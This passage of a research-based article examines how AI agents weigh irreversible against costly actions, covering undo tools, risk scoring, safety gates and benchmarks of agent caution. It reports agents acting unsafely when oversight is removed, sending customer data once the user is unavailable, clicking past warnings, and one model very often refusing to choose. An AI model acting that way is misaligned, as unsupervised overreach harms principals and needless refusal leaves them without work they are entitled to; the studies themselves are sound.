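| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| Edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | File left alone |

The outcomes were the same for all four versions of the file, which differed in their characters and line endings. When a method left the file alone, the agent's mistake remained for a person to fix. That is better than erasing the colleague's work, a loss the person might not notice.

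The usual way to undo a commit in Git is to move the branch back by one version. In the ordinary case, this restored everything the researchers measured. It failed when the programmer was partway through a merge, which combines two lines of work, because it restored the files but not the markers recording the unfinished merge. It also stopped working once a colleague added a commit after the agent's, because the same command then removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

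A subtler failure occurred in SQLite, a small database program. An agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action also deleted the colleague's row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that compared it only with that state would have counted the recovery as a success.

When the agent changed existing rows instead, the tool saved the change before the call returned, so SQLite's "rollback" command, which cancels only unsaved changes, could no longer undo it. The researchers could still restore the old value if they had recorded it beforehand. Their reversal ran only if the row still held the agent's value, so it did not overwrite a colleague's later correction.

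In the browser tests, the researchers typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. Whether they could depended on the browser and the page. When they reopened the tab, unsaved text in a plain box returned in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. If they restarted Chromium or Firefox instead, that text was lost. Unsaved text in a rich editor, which allows formatting such as bold and italics, was lost in all three browsers. A page that saved every keystroke locally kept the whole draft. If a page saved only the first edit, the rest was lost unless the browser restored it.

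Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, using invented files and considering one edit at a time. The results show that the failures can happen, but not how often they happen in real work. The researchers also ran the recovery procedures themselves, so the results don't show how an agent behaves after making a mistake.

### What an agent can do about it

The precaution that takes the least effort is to check an action while it can still be undone. After booking a flight, the agent can immediately compare the confirmation with the principal's request and note when free cancellation ends. If it has several actions to check, it should start with the one that will stop being undoable soonest. For an email, checking the recipient before sending is safer than relying on having 30 seconds to undo it.

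An agent can also choose an action that stays undoable for longer, such as moving a file to the trash instead of deleting it permanently. Sometimes the longer window costs extra. In the flight example, a late discovery made the expected loss from a wrong booking about $110. If the agent books the wrong flight 5% of the time, it is worth paying up to about $5.50 extra (5% of $110) for a fully refundable ticket.

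When neither option is available, the agent can delay the final step by leaving an email as a draft or holding a fare without paying. *CoAgent* (2026) builds a similar delay into a system where several agents work at once. Before a tool changes anything, it saves what is needed to undo the change, such as a copy of a database it is about to delete. Outside emails and payments can't be undone, so the system blocks them until the agents ahead in its ordering have finalized their work. Otherwise, it might have to undo work that an email or payment depended on after it had gone out. The system deletes the saved copies once an agent's work is final, so they don't protect against mistakes noticed later.

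A backup can be empty or incomplete without anyone noticing, so Google's engineers insist on full test restores. They also warn against relying on replication, which keeps several copies of a database in sync, because a mistaken deletion spreads to every copy. An agent that is about to delete something important should therefore confirm that a backup exists and that somebody can restore it.

Even a successful undo may leave some of the harm in place, so *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences. *Task-State Governance* (2026) applies this to a screen that previews what a rollback would restore and marks the effects the system can't compensate for automatically. An agent reporting a mistake could do the same, for example by telling its principal that it has corrected the price list but three customers have already ordered at the wrong price.

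These designs put the precautions into the software around the agent, so they are not evidence that an agent would take them unprompted. The PocketOS agent did not, but one incident isn't enough to tell how common this is. Evidence from everyday use is also hard to interpret, because Claude Code instructs the agent to consider reversibility, and a careful agent may just be following its prompt. A fair test would leave out such instructions, offer two ways to do a task that stay undoable for different lengths of time, and record which one the agent chose and whether it checked the result while it could still undo it.

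Waghmare and Sufi's tool records have an optional field for how long an action can be undone. If a booking tool returned the cancellation deadline with each confirmation, the software that runs the agent could schedule a check before the deadline, whether or not the agent would have scheduled one itself.

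## Ranking a small permanent action against a large reversible one

Suppose an agent arranging a client's visit is about to book $4,000 of hotel rooms, fully refundable until Friday, and send the client a one-line email confirming lunch, which nobody can unsend. The four views differ on which step needs more care. Waghmare and Sufi put a booking that can be compensated in R2 and an email to an outsider in R4, so their policy is stricter about the email. An expected-loss rule is stricter about the booking if a wrong booking would cost more to put right than a wrong email. A spending cap applies only to the booking, and an agent that relies on its own judgement could be more careful about either step.

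A small experiment seems to favour the stricter treatment of email. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for emailing a professor and 2.40 for checking which file to submit as a graded assignment, even though the researchers had rated the assignment as higher in stakes. But the tasks differ in more than reversibility. The agent sent the email without showing it to anyone first, which all 20 students objected to, while for the assignment it only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which difference mattered. None of the tasks involved a large purchase, so the students never faced a choice like the one between the booking and the email.

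### Three ways to combine the factors

Four actions with invented losses show where the methods give different rankings. Each action has a 2% chance of being wrong. A mistaken booking costs $40 of someone's time and $60 in bank charges before the refund arrives. A mistaken lunch email causes $10 worth of confusion.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Rank with reversibility first | Rank by expected loss |
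|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 final transfer | $4,100 | $82.00 | 1 | 1 |
| $4,000 refundable booking | $100 | $2.00 | 3 | 2 |
| One-line email | $10 | $0.20 | 2 | 3 |
| Private edit with a saved copy | $5 | $0.10 | 4 | 4 |

Putting reversibility first means sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them and using size only to break ties. *L3M* (2026), which describes the software around an agent, leaves size out entirely. The software computes each tool's tier from the least reversible effect the tool can have. A tool's author can declare it harder to undo than its computed tier indicates, but the system won't start if the author declares it easier. Because the tier doesn't depend on an estimate of loss, a bad estimate can't lower it.

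The drawback is that the ordering holds regardless of the amounts at stake, so a permanent action that could lose ten cents ranks above a reversible one that could lose $10,000. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) discusses the same rigidity in agents that put obeying norms ahead of earning reward. In its example, one action breaks no norm and earns a reward of 10, while another has an expected violation of 0.2 and earns 15. A strict ordering always picks the first. The paper proposes a tolerance margin, so that the agent ignores differences in violation too small to matter. An operator could likewise ignore permanent losses below $25, which would move the lunch email below the booking and leave the transfer at the top. However, someone has to choose the margin, and applying it requires the loss estimate that the strict ordering did not need.

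A single score multiplies the factors instead. The expected loss already includes reversibility, through the share of the amount that nobody can recover, so the booking ranks above the email. A score that adds its factors can rate a large, permanent action too low. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) rates add-on skills for agents from 0 to 3 on five dimensions and adds the results, weighting irreversibility by 1.5 and blast radius by 2. A skill with the maximum on both and zero on the rest scores 10.5 / 2.7, or about 3.9 out of 10, which the scheme labels benign. That may suit its purpose of finding malicious skills, but an agent about to delete every customer record should not get a low score just because no attacker is involved.

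Weights fixed by action type ignore the action's size. *Recursive Governance* (2026) assigns a weight of 5.0 to tools that make irreversible changes and 2.5 to tools that make reversible ones, regardless of the size of the change.

The product score depends on a good estimate of the loss, which is harder to get for an email than for a booking. Suppose most mistaken emails cost $10, but a few offend the client and lose a $20,000 contract. If more than about one mistaken email in 220 loses the contract, the average loss exceeds the booking's $100 and the ranking reverses. Few people could say whether the true figure is one in 100 or one in 1,000. This is the best argument for putting reversibility first, since the hotel's refund policy limits the loss on the booking but nothing similar does so for the email. The argument is weaker when the email's wording leaves little room for harm.

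In the third method, reversibility determines which safeguards are available, and size determines how much to spend on them. *CASEL* gives the most explicit version. For each safeguard m, its controller computes

cost(m) = γ × p × c + λ × k + μ × q

where p is the probability that the action is wrong, c is the consequence if it is, and γ is the fraction of errors that get past the safeguard. The computing cost is k, the burden on people is q, and λ and μ are the weights on those two costs. The controller picks the available safeguard with the lowest total. It can run a call directly, verify it with a further check, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy or trial run), or send it to a person for approval. A sandbox works only for actions that someone can reverse or rehearse, while approval is reserved for those that are harder to take back.

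The paper assumes that verification lets through 42% of errors, a sandbox 15% and human approval 4%. Applying those figures to the four actions, with invented prices of $0.20 for verification, $0.40 for a trial run and $1 for approval, gives these totals:

| Action | Run directly | Verify | Trial run | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 final transfer | $82.00 | $34.64 | Unavailable | **$4.28** |
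| $4,000 refundable booking | $2.00 | $1.04 | **$0.70** | $1.08 |
| One-line email | **$0.20** | $0.28 | Unavailable | $1.01 |
| Private edit with a saved copy | **$0.10** | $0.24 | $0.42 | Unavailable |

The trial run for the booking works only if the hotel lets the agent hold the rooms and check the details before paying. In that case, the agent interrupts a person only about the transfer. If approval were the only safeguard, an agent following the expected-loss rule would also ask about the booking, since its $2 expected loss is more than the $1 cost of a question. An agent following a strict reversibility rule would ask about the email and the transfer.

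### What it costs to give up the chance to wait

The scores so far treat the available information as fixed. If more information will arrive later, a permanent action has a further disadvantage, because it commits the principal before then. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed this argument for decisions about natural land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. A developer can put off clearing a forest until next year, but can't restore it once it's cleared, even if it turns out to have been worth more standing.

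Suppose a supplier offers a bakery's agent special flour on Monday for a wedding order. The couple will decide on Tuesday whether to go ahead with the order, and there is a 60% chance that they will. With the flour, the bakery makes $300 if they do and loses $200 if they don't.

| Choice on Monday | Order goes ahead (60%) | Order falls through (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, with no way to cancel | $300 | −$200 | $100 |
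| Accept, with a $50 cancellation fee | $300 | −$50 | $160 |
| Accept, with free cancellation | $300 | $0 | $180 |
| Wait, then decide on Tuesday | $300 | $0 | $180 |

If the agent compares only accepting with refusing, it accepts, because $100 is more than nothing. But waiting is worth $180. The difference is the option value of waiting:

option value = average result of deciding after learning − best average result of deciding now

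Here that is $180 − $100 = $80. The agent should wait unless the delay would cost more than $80, for instance because the supplier might sell the flour to someone else.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the value of keeping a choice open can never be negative, since a person who waits to learn more can still make the choice they would have made anyway. This value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so a principal who cares only about average outcomes should still give something up to keep the choice open. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) credits the 1974 papers with establishing the case for delay when the choice is all or nothing, as with sending an email. Later economists doubted that the case extends to choices of degree, such as how much to invest. Narain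 and colleagues argue that it usually does, with two exceptions that they consider unlikely to matter in practice.

In the same example, accepting on Monday is as good as waiting if cancellation is free, $20 worse if it carries a $50 fee, and $80 worse if it is impossible. The loss rises gradually with the cost of undoing, which supports adding a penalty to permanent actions rather than always ranking them above reversible ones. An expected-loss rule can include this penalty if waiting is one of the choices it compares.

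OECD's *Quasi-option value* stresses that delay has no quasi-option value unless it brings information that could change the decision. The extra weight given to an action for being permanent therefore disappears when there is nothing to learn by waiting. Holding the lunch confirmation until Wednesday gains nothing if the client has already agreed to Thursday, but it may gain a lot if the principal often changes plans. *Revisable by Design* considers a principal who changes an instruction partway through a task. An agent that has already taken a conflicting irreversible action can't fully satisfy the new instruction.

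Waiting can close off choices too. The agent may lose the hotel rooms if it hesitates, and submitting a tender late is as permanent a failure as submitting a mistaken one. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) compares what the agent would gain from the next piece of information with what it would lose by the delay. It recommends taking actions that are about to expire before those that will still be available later. On that advice, the agent would hold the rooms tonight and leave the email as a draft if the principal is due to confirm the schedule in the morning.

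The size of the option value varies a lot in practice. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the cost of committing early came to more than 75% of what people were willing to pay. Neither study involved delegating to software, but the Costa Rican result suggests that an operator may gain more from a better estimate of the loss than from an added penalty for irreversibility.

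*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which approaches the problem through insurance, proves that permission to take an action always has a positive price, relative to a safe alternative, if the action could cause an irreversible loss that nothing offsets. But the capital needed to cover everything the agent is allowed to do rises only if the new action is worse than the worst one already permitted. If an agent can already make final transfers of $50,000, letting it confirm lunches does not increase the capital needed.

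### Why a coarse grid can get the order wrong

Many organisations avoid these calculations by using a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity categories in which each cell is labelled low, medium, high or similar. An operator could build a similar grid for agents, with "reversible" and "irreversible" on one side and "small" and "large" on the other. The booking and the email would both be medium, so the grid would not help the operator choose which to check.

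*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that such grids can also rank risks in the wrong order. Typical matrices can correctly compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. They perform worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, the grid splits each scale at 0.5, and likelihood always equals 0.75 − severity. A hazard with severity 0.10 has likelihood 0.65, which puts it in the medium category, though its risk (likelihood × severity) is only 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales falls in the low category, but its risk is 0.14. Every medium hazard in this example has a smaller risk than every low one, so a manager would do better by choosing at random.

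Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the cause of these errors. Combinations with equal risk lie on a curve, because a rise in one factor offsets a fall in the other, but the cell boundaries are straight lines. Every curve therefore crosses cells that also contain larger and smaller risks. Finer cells reduce the errors but don't remove them. A grid needs at least three labels, and must never place a high cell beside a low one, even to separate the highest risks reliably from the lowest.

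The unrecovered loss on an action is the amount at stake multiplied by the share that nobody can recover, so a grid of size against reversibility can rank a larger loss below a smaller one. If "large" begins at $1,000, a $900 order that takes $200 of work to reverse counts as low because it is small and reversible, and a lunch email that could lose $10 counts as medium because it can't be unsent. Replacing the labels with ranks from 1 to 5 and multiplying them doesn't help. An article from the publisher Wolters Kluwer criticises this practice in British aviation guidance, because ranks give only an order, and a rank of 4 need not mean twice as much as a rank of 2.

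How often this matters in practice is less clear. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, placed 12 hazards of blood transfusion in a matrix. As in Cox's example, the severe ones were rarer. The low category covered risks that differed a thousandfold, but no hazard rated low was a greater risk than one rated medium until the researchers added invented hazards that followed the same statistical pattern. They recommend using a matrix to inform decisions but not to make them. For an agent's payments, the gate can usually read the amount from the call and calculate a loss, so there is little reason to use a matrix. A matrix remains useful for messages and deletions with no figure attached.

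### The CASEL simulation

*CASEL* tests several of these ideas against each other in a simulation with no real agent or tools. Each of its 20 runs used a different random seed and contained 120,000 test actions, in 6,000 tasks of 20 actions. 58% of the actions only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. Each action had a true probability of failure and a true consequence between 0 and 1, but the controller received only noisy estimates of both. It used a separate set of 40,000 actions to adjust its failure estimates to the observed rates.

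The controller uses reversibility mainly to choose safeguards. It estimates an action's consequence by multiplying a fixed severity for the tool by a factor for the call's scope, such as the number of records or the amount. That factor can include the cost of rolling the action back, so reversibility can also affect the consequence estimate.

The gates below all had the same computing budget. The researchers counted a task as harmful if any failed action in it had a consequence of 0.45 or more. Total harm is the sum of the consequences of all failed actions in a task.

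| How the gate allocates safeguards | Harmful tasks | Average total harm | Actions sent to a person | Tasks with no failed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to fail first | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% | 48.79% |
| Largest consequence first | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% | 43.54% |
| Largest product of the two first | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% | 46.26% |
| CASEL's cost formula | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% | 47.01% |
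| CASEL limited to verification | 15.53% | 0.194 | 0% | 46.56% |

With no safeguards at all, 32.76% of tasks were harmful. Taking consequences into account clearly helped, since the gate that looked only at the likelihood of failure had about twice as many harmful tasks as CASEL. The simple product score did slightly better than CASEL on harm but sent 45% more actions to a person. When the researchers matched the two on human effort as well as computing, the product score had 6.22% harmful tasks and an average harm of 0.126, so neither was clearly better. (A version of CASEL with a running budget for each task did worse, with 11.82% harmful tasks.)

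The bottom row shows the paper's test of removing reversibility, which more than doubled the rate of harmful tasks. *CASEL* attributes most of the controller's benefit to matching safeguards to reversibility. But the test also removed the sandbox and human approval, the two safeguards assumed to be strongest in the simulation. A gate that verified every action, using about twice the computation, still left 15.47% of tasks harmful. The drop to 7.02% could therefore come largely from having better safeguards. To isolate the value of knowing what is reversible, the researchers would have to keep all the safeguards but assign them without that knowledge.

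The results in the table depend on how well each safeguard works, which the paper assumes rather than measures. If human approval caught far fewer than 96% of errors, sending more actions to people would prevent less harm. When the researchers halved the effectiveness of every safeguard, CASEL's rate of harmful tasks rose to 21.0%, against 24.3% for the gate based on likelihood of failure, a much smaller lead than before. This test weakened all the safeguards equally, so it doesn't show what would happen if only human approval worked poorly.

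One comparison avoids this assumption. The researchers ranked actions by each score and, at a range of cut-offs, measured the average loss among those that would run without a safeguard. Ranking by the product of likelihood and consequence reduced this loss by 49.2% compared with ranking by likelihood of failure alone, and by 10.1% compared with ranking by consequence alone. This supports the expected-loss view that both factors matter, at least for risks distributed as in the simulation.

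No gate in the study put reversibility first and used size to break ties. The gate that ranked actions by consequence came closest, because irreversible actions had the largest simulated consequences. Irreversible actions made up 14% of all actions, and this gate sent nearly all of them (13.8% of all actions) to a person. It had the fewest harmful tasks but produced the most questions. It also left more total harm than the product score, because it used so much of its budget on permanent actions that more errors got through elsewhere.

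The simulation can't settle the choice between the booking and the email because it contains almost no irreversible actions with consequences as small as the email's. The consequences of irreversible actions lay mainly between 0.55 and 1, and those of reversible actions mainly between 0.15 and 0.70. Under CASEL's formula, an agent would send a lunch email with a consequence of 0.05 unchecked even if it had a 20% chance of being wrong, because the expected harm would be too small to justify verification. Whether that is wise depends on how often an email that looks trivial turns out not to be, which the simulation can't measure.

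## Whether agents grow more careful as the amounts grow

CASEL's simulated controller becomes more careful as the possible loss grows, because its formula multiplies by the consequence. A language model that decides for itself when to ask has no such formula, so someone has to measure how its behaviour changes with the amount. If a gate holds every payment above $1,000, the model's own caution matters only for smaller payments. An operator who relies on the model's trained judgement instead needs that caution at every amount, and there may be no gate for messages and deletions.

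### How to test for monotone caution

Suppose a bakery wants to know whether its invoicing agent shows monotone caution, meaning caution that never falls as the stakes rise. A tester writes a scenario in which a regular supplier's invoice arrives with a new bank account number, then varies only the amount. The new account number gives the agent a reason to ask before paying. Without it, the agent might pay at every amount, and the tester would learn little.

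The amounts should rise by equal ratios, such as $10, $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, because equal steps of $10,000 would skip all the bakery's ordinary bills. The agent handles the invoice many times at each amount, starting afresh each time. The tester records how often it asks the principal, how often it checks the account number some other way, and how often it pays without doing either. The same design works for email if the tester varies the number of recipients and keeps the message the same.

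Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, used a grid of this kind to test whether six models, each acting as a user's assistant, would accept money for an inconvenience such as waiting an hour for an appointment. The rewards ran from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 logarithmic steps. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers to find the reward at which each model accepted half the time. For the hour's wait, it ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A tester could fit the same kind of curve to find the amount at which an agent asks half the time, then compare it with the threshold from the expected-loss rule, which was $50 for final transfers in the earlier example.

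The number of runs limits how small a change the test can detect. If r is the true rate of asking and n is the number of runs, then

standard error of the measured rate = √(r × (1 − r) / n)

With 50 runs and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. For the difference between two such levels it is about 10 points. Here are some invented results:

| Invoice amount | Runs in which the agent asks, of 50 | Rate of asking |
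|---|---|---|
| $10 | 4 | 8% |
| $100 | 9 | 18% |
| $1,000 | 24 | 48% |
| $10,000 | 20 | 40% |
| $100,000 | 41 | 82% |

The rate falls only once, between $1,000 and $10,000. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because if the true rate were the same at both levels, a drop at least this large would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time. With 800 runs at each of these levels, the standard error of the difference would shrink to about 2.5 points, and an 8-point drop would be unlikely to occur by chance.

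A count of reversals can also be misleading. An agent that never asks or always asks has no reversals. An agent that ignores the amount and asks at random half the time would show about two reversals in the four comparisons. The tester should therefore also report how far the rate of asking rises from the smallest amount to the largest, which is 74 points in the example.

### Changing one feature of a risky task

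In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond when one feature of a task becomes riskier. They started with 157 records of agents using tools in situations where something could go wrong without an attacker. They cut each record off at a critical decision and had a model write the next thought and action. They also made versions of the records that changed one of six risk factors and, as far as possible, nothing else.

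| Risk factor | Example of a change | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity | A transfer of $500 becomes one of $500,000 | 106 |
| Scale | A message to one person goes to all employees | 84 |
| Target susceptibility | The data are health records instead of system logs | 129 |
| System dependency | The file is a company-wide template instead of a personal draft | 73 |
| Oversight | The action runs without the usual confirmation prompt | 71 |
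| Reversibility | A deletion becomes permanent instead of recoverable | 112 |

Transaction magnitude counts as harm intensity, and the number of people or records an action directly affects counts as scale. The researchers gave 20 models 1,249 items, which included the original scenarios and some versions that made the risk harder to spot. Three language models then judged whether each action was safe. In a validation sample, a larger panel of five judges agreed with human reviewers about safety 79% of the time, so small differences between rates mean little.

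In half of the items, the agent could do what the user wanted without causing the harm, and the five leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of these. In the other half, any direct way of fulfilling the request caused the harm, so the agent had to stop, ask or suggest something else. The same models acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of those items.

Sometimes the agent grew more careful as the potential harm grew. In one scenario, a user wanted a computer shut down at midnight. The agent clicked through a warning about unsaved work in a video editor, but it waited when the computer was moving a database.

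The averages are less encouraging. On the items with no safe way to comply, the mean unsafe rate was 57% when the researchers varied scale, compared with 60% for oversight, 41% for target susceptibility and 38% for harm intensity. Shang and colleagues name oversight and scale as the two worst factors, so the rate for reversibility was no higher than 57%.

These figures are only weak evidence that agents pay less attention to the number of people affected than to the size of a payment. The researchers varied a factor only where the scenario already contained something suitable to change, so each factor has its own set of scenarios, and those for scale may have been harder. Harm intensity also covers the content of messages and leaked data, and only 17 of the 157 original records concerned finance.

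Shang and colleagues avoided this problem for scale and oversight by comparing each edited scenario with its own original, using nine of the models. Of the 78 cases in which a model had acted safely in the original scenario, 14 (17.9%) became unsafe when the scale changed. When the researchers removed oversight, 45 of 86 safe cases (52.3%) became unsafe.

Where an edit raised the scale, each switch looks like a reversal, because the agent went from careful to careless as the number of people grew. But some switches would happen by chance, since an agent that ignored scale and acted safely 82% of the time would also switch in about 18% of cases. The count also omits cases where an agent acted unsafely at first and became careful when more people were involved. Testing whether caution never falls as scale grows requires counting switches in both directions.

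The effect of oversight is large enough to take more seriously. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send a file of customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers to a marketing agency. Eight of the nine models handled the original request safely. In the edited version, the user approves sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and then becomes unavailable. All nine models sent the file, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 still mentioned the privacy risk. Some of this may be obedience, since the user had given a kind of permission. But a mistake is more likely to do harm when nobody is available to catch it, so an agent following the expected-loss rule should take more care.

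### Why one change does not trace a curve

Each of these edits gives two data points, one before the change and one after. They can show whether an agent became more careful, but not the amount at which it starts to ask, or whether it stops asking again at some larger amount. The edits also vary in size. One may take a message from a single reader to a whole company, while another adds a few files to a deletion, so an average over them can't be plotted against dollars or recipients.

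Testing whether caution responds to size also requires a scenario in which going ahead is right when little is at stake and wrong when a lot is. If complying is harmful at any size, a perfectly careful agent acts safely both before and after the edit, so its results look the same as those of an agent that is always careful regardless of size. The changed account number on the bakery's invoice works because a phone call to the supplier costs more than a $10 mistake and far less than a $100,000 one.

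### Gambles from $10 to $10 million

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used a logarithmic grid in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, but for gambles instead of tool calls. They offered models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with even odds. A gamble worth $10 on average, for example, paid either $5 or $15. They varied the sure sum in 41 steps, offered each choice 50 times, and found the sum that the model treated as equal to the gamble. They then repeated this for larger gambles, up to an average of $10 million.

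A risk-neutral model values a gamble that pays $10 on average the same as a sure $10. A risk-averse model will accept a smaller sure amount in place of the gamble, and the difference between that amount and $10 measures how risk-averse it is.

| Model | Discount on a $10 gamble | Discount on a $10 million gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
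| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Within 4% of zero | Within 4% of zero |
| Qwen3 8B | Within 4% of zero | Within 4% of zero |

All four frontier models became more risk-averse as the sums grew, while the two smaller open-weight models showed no trend. Claude Opus 5 would accept about $9.50 for certain in place of the smallest gamble and about $8.5 million in place of the largest. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the frontier models may be reproducing a human pattern from their training data, or that safety training may have taught them to be more careful when the consequences are larger, but the results don't show which explanation is right.

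The table measures models' dislike of risk, which is different from asking before acting, so it doesn't show that four models have monotone caution and two lack it. Under the expected-loss rule, an agent asks about large final transfers even if it has no dislike of risk. Llama and Qwen could therefore pass a test of monotone caution on invoices, and a model that turns down large gambles could still pay a large invoice without checking it. In the gambles, the size of a sum does affect what the frontier models choose, which monotone caution requires.

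They also show that a trial with small sums can mislead an operator. In separate gambles worth about ten tokens each, GPT-5.6 Sol chose by average payoff almost perfectly, however the researchers phrased the question. Someone who saw only those results would not have expected it to give up 8% of a large gamble. An operator who tests a payment agent on $20 purchases has the same problem predicting how it will handle large ones.

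Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's choices between lotteries may not predict how it behaves as an agent. The odds can also differ, since a gamble that pays either of two sums with equal probability is very different from a payment that is right 98% of the time and disastrous otherwise. The researchers list rare, extreme losses among the cases that still need testing.

### Choosing for somebody else

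An agent usually risks its principal's money, so it matters whether a model is more careful when it chooses for a person. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by having a model choose between gambles and sure amounts of tokens, and telling it who would receive them. The tokens had no stated value. Each gamble paid ten tokens on average, and the sure amounts rose in whole tokens, so a result of about 9.5 means that the model considered only the average payoff.

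Five of the nine models distinguished between recipients, and each was at least as careful for a person as for any other recipient. Kimi K3 valued the gamble at 9.60 sure tokens when choosing for itself but at 7.76 when choosing for a person. The figures were 9.10 and 7.98 for Claude Opus 5, and 9.50 and 8.34 for GLM-5.2. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick showed smaller differences. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B made no meaningful distinction.

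The researchers then told the models that each token was worth $10 to the person. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 5 became more careful, Claude Opus 5 stayed about as careful, and GPT-5.6 Sol still chose by the average. So an operator can't assume that a model will be more careful because the money belongs to a customer. At the other extreme, Mikaelson and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 very often refused to choose. A payment agent that refused at every amount would have no payments to reverse, but it would be no use to the bakery.

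Older models also differed in how they responded to stakes. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had three models play a repeated game in which each player could cooperate or take advantage of the other, with all payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o acted more selfishly as the payoffs shrank, Mistral Large tended to do so as they grew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern.

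### How quickly the response to size flattens

Even an agent whose caution always rises could respond too weakly to matter. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, measured how strongly models respond to size when they judge a sum of money. They asked models how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50, and fitted a curve of the form

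strength of rating = constant × amount^ρ

where ρ is an exponent. If ρ is 1, ten times the money gets ten times the rating. Smaller exponents mean a flatter response.

| Exponent ρ | Effect of ten times the amount |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rating 10 times as strong |
| 0.88 | Rating 7.6 times as strong |
| 0.37 | Rating 2.3 times as strong |
| 0.01 | Rating 1.02 times as strong |

When nine models rated each sum in a separate prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. The usual estimate for people, which is based on choices rather than ratings, is about 0.88. The exponents were low partly because the models often rated even small sums near the top of the scale, which left little room to rate larger sums higher.

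The response became much steeper when models could compare the sums. When two of the models rated all the sums in one prompt, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. When they rated the sums one at a time but could see their earlier ratings, their average exponents were between 0.34 and 0.56.

An agent that sees only one invoice is in much the same position as a model rating one sum alone. If its caution flattens in the same way, showing it the supplier's last few bills could make an unusually large invoice stand out. Marks and Vollberg didn't test this, but the bakery could test it by running its grid of invoices twice, once with the earlier bills and once without.

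A model's decisions can depend on the amounts even when its ratings stay flat. When the same models chose between a gamble and a sure sum, most of them usually picked the option with the higher average payoff, and five took the gamble in at least 94% of the cases where it was better. Their ratings of how outcomes would feel did not reliably explain these choices. Size may have counted for more in the choices because the models were comparing two sums side by side.

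### When the prompt states the cost of an error

If an agent doesn't grow careful enough on its own as the amounts grow, an operator might tell it how bad a mistake would be. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models act on such statements when they answer factual questions. The prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a threshold, and gave the score for abstaining. Relative to abstaining, a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains at a 50% threshold, and nine times as much at 90%, so a model that follows the rule should answer fewer questions at the higher threshold.

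Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models. With a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to the prompt raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 points with that line, when there was little room for an increase, and by 5.5 points without it, when there was plenty. The wording of the options therefore mattered far more than the stakes of an error.

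One of Moon's measures would also suit a test of agents. If a model declines a question at one threshold, it should not answer it at a higher one. Some versions broke this kind of rule on up to 40% of the questions. Similarly, a tester can count the invoices that an agent queries at $1,000 but pays at $10,000, which would catch reversals that cancel out in the average.

Uncertainty about the answers can't explain the whole failure. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct and asked only whether to give it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. By contrast, the model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained on worked examples nearly always chose correctly once it had the probability. Training can evidently teach the calculation, and Reinforced Hesitation, a method that penalises wrong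 answers more heavily than abstentions, is meant to build the same habit through rewards.

Larger models do better, though not well. Moon recounts a study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that never answered.

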